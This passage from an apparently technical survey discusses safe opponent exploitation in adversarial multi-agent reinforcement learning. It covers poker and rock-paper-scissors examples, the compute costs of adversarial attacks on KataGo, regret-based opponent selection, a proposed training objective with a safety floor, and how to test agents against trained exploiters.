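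With no protection (q = 1), ABD won 4.2 a hand in Leduc poker against a predictable opponent, compared with 1 for the earlier method. Against 1,000 random strategies, the difference was much smaller (2.54 to 2.48).

Milec and colleagues prove that ABD produces a restricted Nash response if each portfolio contains every deterministic strategy that no other strategy dominates. In Battleships on a five-by-five grid, this could require about 10²⁵ strategies. Their Leduc portfolio had only two strategies, and with so few, ABD could not produce an unexploitable strategy at any setting of q. In the large Battleships game, ABD found the opponent's weakness with a portfolio of three strategies, but that experiment tested only exploitation, not safety.

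### Guarantees with approximate strategies

Both the rule for gifts and Li and Huang's budget require an upper bound on a strategy's exploitability. For a neural network in a large game, a trained attacker provides only a lower bound. If a learner has a reserve of 0.1 and plays a strategy whose exploitability is wrongly estimated to be at most 0.1, the reserve can become negative.

A bandit's guarantee is less affected by inaccurate networks because it depends on the payoffs the agent receives. However, it limits only how much worse the agent does than the cautious policy. If that policy has an exploitability of 0.05, an opponent could win a further 50 points over 1,000 rounds.

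Some researchers have therefore changed the standard. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2023) starts from an approximate equilibrium strategy and requires that adapting never take the agent below that strategy's worst possible result. Ge and colleagues similarly ask that trying to exploit opponents not make an agent more exploitable.

Rewarding a network for staying close to equilibrium play does not guarantee that it will lose less to an equilibrium player. Caen and colleagues roughly doubled the influence of the equilibrium strategy in StratFormer, the Leduc agent that learns from both equilibrium play and best responses. The average gain fell from 0.106 to 0.009 big blinds a hand, as expected, but the loss to an equilibrium player rose from 0.050 to 0.166. The modified version had only one short test, so some of the difference may be noise. In Li and Huang's agent, raising the exploitability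 budget from 0.15 to 0.30 increased the gain on a set of six opponents from 0.160 to 0.234, and the highest exploitability was 0.254, still within the new budget.

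## What is still missing for adversarial multi-agent reinforcement learning?

Robust few-shot methods assume that a designer can list the tasks, measure how far apart they are, find the hardest one with little compute and compare losses between them. They also assume that a task stays the same while the learner adapts to it. Opponents can break all of these assumptions. Each problem has a partial solution, and the solutions can be combined in a single training objective. Searching for damaging opponents takes the most compute, and one such search in Go took about 2,223 GPU-days. DUOS, the update rule that trains against exploiters, comes closest to combining the solutions, but mainly in games with two moves.

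### Listing the opponents

Collins and colleagues prove a guarantee for TR-MAML that covers an opponent who picks one training policy per match and keeps it. It does not cover an opponent who switches policies mid-match, for example by mostly playing rock until the learner favours paper and then mostly playing scissors. Each of these moves could come from a training policy, but no single training policy would switch in this way.

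The formal fix is to define a task as an opponent's policy for a whole match, including every reaction to the learner. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, and any opponent who randomises is equivalent to a mixture of them. A complete list of these policies would therefore extend the theorem to every possible opponent, but it would be far too long to use, even for a few rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

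Even with unlimited computing power, worst-case training against all possible opponents would remove the reason to adapt. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, uniform random play already gives the best possible guarantee. The worst case has to be taken over a set of opponents larger than the training pool but much smaller than the set of all opponents, and choosing that set requires a measure of how different two opponents are.

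### Measuring the distance between opponents

When two opponents use the same type of network, the distance between their weights is a poor measure of how differently they play. Reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights without changing its moves, and a tiny change to one weight can reverse a close decision. A handwritten program has no weights to compare. Parameter distances work best when a few meaningful settings define the opponent, such as the speed and steering of a rival car.

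Another option is to compare behaviour. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) does this for members of a team, by comparing two policies' action probabilities in the same situation and averaging over a sample of situations. In the notation of *Graph-SND* (2026), slightly simplified,

d(i, j) = average over sampled observations o of W(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o))

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. If any two different moves are a distance of 1 apart, a rock-lover and a scissors-lover are 0.4 apart. The KL divergence is less suitable here because, as *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, it becomes infinite for deterministic policies, which reinforcement learning often produces.

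The choice of situations matters as much as the formula. An opponent who imitates a rock-lover for ten rounds and then attacks is at distance 0 from a real rock-lover if the sample covers only those ten rounds. The sample should therefore come from whole matches against the learner, so the distances change as the learner does. This comparison also requires both opponents to have the same observations and actions. *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and Ai, 2024) instead learns a distance from data, which a designer can restrict to chosen aspects of behaviour.

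A third way to compare policies is by their results. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) combines a measure of behaviour with policies' results against different opponents. Results show whether a difference in behaviour matters, but only against the opponents tested. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays the three moves in strict rotation averages 0 against an opponent that always plays the same move. Uniformly random play also averages 0 against such an opponent, but the rotating program is far easier to beat.

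The table compares three pairs of rock-paper-scissors opponents. The first two numeric columns show behavioural distances, and the third shows the largest difference in average score against a constant move. The last column shows how much a learner loses per round if it has learned to play against the first opponent, then meets the second and keeps its old reply. When the first opponent plays uniformly, the learner's old reply is also uniform play.

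| Familiar and new opponent | Overall frequencies | Given the previous move | Scores | Cost of the old reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-lover, scissors-lover | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rock-lover, always rock | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Uniform play, strict rotation | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

The first two pairs are equally far apart in behaviour, but only one of them requires a new reply. The loss from keeping the old reply matters most to a learner, because it is the regret that the shift causes before any adaptation. It is not a mathematical distance, since it is 0.4 when the opponent changes from uniform play to a rock-lover and zero in the other direction. Calculating it also requires a best response to every new opponent. A designer could select opponents by behavioural distance, which takes less computation, and then calculate the loss for a sample of them.

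### What a worst opponent costs

Finding a damaging change to an image takes few gradient steps. With 20 steps per attack, 1,000 training updates need 20,000 attack steps. Finding a damaging opponent, by contrast, usually takes a whole reinforcement learning run.

The Go attacks of Wang and colleagues show roughly how much compute is needed. Training the attacker that tricked KataGo into passing took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor (GPU). Training the cyclic attacker took about 2,223 GPU-days, and training KataGo itself took at least 15,881. The table shows how much compute repeated searches would need if each took as much as the cyclic attacker.

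| Search schedule | GPU-days | Relative to KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker | 2,223 | 0.14 times |
| One in each of nine rounds | 20,007 | 1.3 times |
| One for each of 1,000 updates | 2.2 million | 140 times |

Even if each search took only as much compute as the passing attack, 1,000 searches would take more than training KataGo did. A search takes less compute if it starts from an existing attacker. Tseng and colleagues began with an early version of the cyclic attacker, and after 500 GPU-days it won more than 60% of games against their repaired KataGo at a moderate search setting. Nine searches of that size would take 28% of KataGo's training compute, though they might keep finding similar weaknesses.

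All these attackers faced a program with fixed behaviour. Against an agent that adapts, each trial is a whole match or series of matches. In each round of exploiter training for DUOS, Lee and colleagues ran 150 iterations with 64 search directions and 32 series per direction, or at least 307,200 series of 100 matches. The update rule then trained on 102,400 series, so training the exploiter took at least three times as much play as training the update rule.

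In small games, an algorithm can calculate a best response exactly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) report in *Approximate Exploitability* that this takes 30 microseconds in Leduc poker, while learning a best response with their method takes 150 seconds. For larger games, *ApproxED* (2023) proposes learning a function that produces a response to any given strategy, so that training doesn't have to start a new search after every update. Its tests include versions of rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies. Predicting the response to a complete meta-policy would be much harder.

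### Opponents that nobody can beat

A low return may only mean that the opponent is strong, whereas a high loss in few-shot classification usually means that the model has something to learn. Suppose a uniform player joins the rock-paper-scissors pool. Every learner averages 0 against it, so no learner's worst return can be above 0. Uniform play already achieves a worst return of 0, so worst-case training on return does not favor a learner that also earns 0.4 against the other opponents over one that plays uniformly.

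Regret avoids this problem. The learner's regret against the uniform player is 0 whatever it does, while its regret against each of the other three is 0.4 until it finds the right reply. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives this as a reason to choose training tasks by regret, which is low for tasks that are too easy or impossible and highest for those that are difficult but solvable.

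*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to games. It chooses the opponent, an earlier version of the learner, together with the map or racetrack, because an opponent can be difficult in one place and easy in another. In the paper's example, separately choosing the opponent and the map with the highest average regret gives a pair with a regret of 0.4, while the highest-regret pair has a regret of 0.6. In laser tag and car racing, on maps and tracks absent from training, MAESTRO agents scored higher in a round-robin tournament than agents trained with six combinations of existing methods.

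In a fully observable two-player zero-sum game, MAESTRO guarantees that the learner plays an equilibrium policy in every environment of the final training distribution, but only if training reaches an equilibrium. *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that gradient-based training of several agents often fails to converge. Even if training did converge, equilibrium play would not be enough for an agent meant to exploit weak opponents, so that agent would need to train against a more limited set of opponents.

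The harder problem is estimating regret without knowing the best possible return. For laser tag, Samvelyan and colleagues subtract the return the learner expects from the highest return so far on the same map. Luck can distort this estimate. In one round of rock-paper-scissors against a uniform player, the highest return is 1 and the expected return is 0, so the estimated regret is 1, although the true regret is 0. Against a rock-lover whom the learner already exploits fully, the estimate is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Training would therefore keep returning to the uniform player, against whom the learner cannot improve.

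*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) trains a second agent on the same tasks and uses the difference between the two agents' returns. Agents trained on this difference learned less complex behaviour than agents trained on ordinary reward, possibly because the difference is very noisy. It may therefore work better for choosing tasks than as the reward. It also gives no signal when both agents fail. Any pair of ordinary learners would have failed to beat KataGo, so this measure would have made it look unbeatable, although a suitable attacker could beat it almost every time.

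Training cannot remove all regret against opponents who react to the learner. For example, three opponents might each have a different secret move. If the learner opens with that move, the opponent loses every later round. Otherwise, the opponent plays uniformly at random. Over 100 rounds, a player who knows the secret earns 99 points. A learner who doesn't know it has at most a one-in-three chance of opening correctly against at least one of the three, so its regret against that opponent is at least 66. Worst-case regret would concentrate on such opponents, just as worst-case return concentrates on unbeatable ones, so a designer has to leave them out or compare the learner with a player who also doesn't know the secret.

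### Opponents that change during adaptation

Few-shot methods and DiAMetR both assume that early evidence about a task stays relevant. But an opponent can change before the learner finishes adapting, or in response to that adaptation.

Including such changes in training is part of the solution. In exploiter training, DUOS faces six kinds of fixed strategy, one of which plays an almost deterministic policy for 1 to 10 matches and then starts to learn. Fixed strategies make up 15% of that training, split equally among the six kinds, so this opponent accounts for only 2.5%. It also switches at a random time, whereas an exploiter can choose the most damaging time.

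Hostile switches also limit what faster adaptation can achieve. A learner that quickly discards old evidence recovers sooner from a switch, but an opponent can also mislead it with less pretence. The training objective therefore needs a separate limit on losses.

### An objective that combines the repairs

Write θ for the weights of a meta-policy. These stay fixed during a match, while the agent's memory changes as it plays. Let ω be an opponent's policy for the whole match, including its reactions, and J(θ, ω) the agent's average payoff per game. V*(ω) is the highest average payoff that any policy can get against ω, P is the training pool, and v is the value of the game. The repairs then combine as follows:

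minimise over θ: max over Q in U of the average over ω from Q of [V*(ω) − J(θ, ω)]

subject to: J(θ, ψ) ≥ v − ε for every possible opponent ψ

U contains every distribution Q of opponents whose distance D(P, Q) from the pool P is at most ρ. D can be the smallest average behavioural distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q. In the 90/5/5 rock-paper-scissors pool, ρ = 0.04 would allow 10% of all opponents to change from rock-lovers to scissors-lovers, since the two types are 0.4 apart and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Facing only scissors-lovers would require ρ = 0.38. The KL limit in DiAMetR doesn't measure how unusual new opponents are. If new opponents replace 20% of each type in the pool, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.22 whether or not they resemble the old ones.

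ρ determines which opponents the agent learns to exploit, and the constraint limits the agent's expected loss against any other opponent to ε per game. If ε is 0.02, the agent's expected loss over 100 games of rock-paper-scissors is at most 2 points. If ε is 0, the agent has to play uniformly at random throughout, because rock-paper-scissors has no gifts (moves that lose on average against an equilibrium strategy).

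A training round could have four steps:

1. Freeze θ but let the agent keep adapting, and train an exploiter to earn as much as possible over whole matches.
2. Generate opponents within the distance limit on which the agent's estimated regret is high.
3. Train a response to each of them, to improve the estimate of V*(ω).
4. Train the agent on the new mixture, with a penalty if the exploiter has pushed it below the safety floor.

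The parts already exist separately.

| Part | Existing version | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that adapts to opponents | AlphaExploitem, by Murgoci and colleagues | A set of shifts chosen to be difficult |
| Uncertainty set | DiAMetR | Opponents, and shifts during adaptation |
| Choosing opponents by regret | MAESTRO | Adaptation over a series of games |
| Exploiter of the whole adaptation process | DUOS | A safety floor, and tests in large games |
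| Safety floor | Restricted responses, as used by Milec and colleagues | A way to learn the opponent model during play |

The safety floor is the hardest part to verify, because it may not hold even if an exploiter fails to break it. In small games, it is simpler to check that the agent's strategy for each game has an exploitability of at most ε. This guarantees that no opponent can win more than ε per game on average, however it manipulates the agent between games. Li and Huang's poker agent performs this check before it changes strategy. For a neural network in a large game, the exploiter is often the only practical test, and a cautious designer would aim for a lower ε than the application requires.

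### A test that would count

A convincing test would start with several pools of opponents that played no part in training or in the choice of settings. The pools would lie at increasing distances from the training pool. To make "unseen" measurable, the results would report each pool's behavioural distance from the training pool and how much the agent loses by keeping its old reply. Each pool would need perhaps 100 opponents, because with 12 opponents the worst 10% is about one player.

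Some of these opponents would switch policy mid-match, either at random times or once the agent began to win. Running the same matches with an agent that is told of each switch immediately would show how much reward an agent loses by noticing switches late.

After the designers had fixed every setting, a separate team would train new exploiters against the agent while it continued to adapt. Tseng and colleagues define training-compute robustness as the compute needed to train an adversary that can defeat a system. Reporting each exploiter's winnings after it had used 1%, 5% and 25% of the agent's training compute would follow this definition and cover much of the range of compute used in the Go attacks. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained separate exploiters for each seat in three-player Liar's Poker. Their average reward fell from about 1 unit a round against an early version of the agent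 to about 0.25 against later ones.

Several exploiters are necessary because a single one can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's strength. Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess program at different stages of its training. Their method beat the version from 50,000 training steps but none of the versions from 100,000 steps or later. They think it had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against the later versions.

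The exploiters should also face players whose exploitability is known. In a simplified form of no-limit Texas Hold'em, Timbers and colleagues' method found 99% of the exploitability of a random player but only 69% for a player who always calls. An exploiter that misses nearly a third of such an obvious weakness could miss much more in an adaptive agent.

Exact exploitability can be computed for games larger than Leduc, which has 936 information sets (situations that a player can distinguish) according to Caen and colleagues. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes it for games more than 10,000 times as large. These games would be good test beds for strategies in single games. However, an adaptive agent's strategy depends on the whole match, and even ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors have about 3.5 billion possible histories.

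The results would consist of average regret, regret on the worst 10% of opponents, and the most that any exploiter won. Murgoci and colleagues also report the share of a best response's winnings, but this measure is unreliable for players close to equilibrium because it divides by a number near zero. Regret is therefore safer for a mixed pool.

Matches between agents cannot replace tests against exploiters. In one Leduc test by Timbers and colleagues, a nearly unexploitable program beat a neural network by 0.72 a game, only 30% of what a best response would have won. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that agents that are easy to exploit can score well in tests against fixed opponents.
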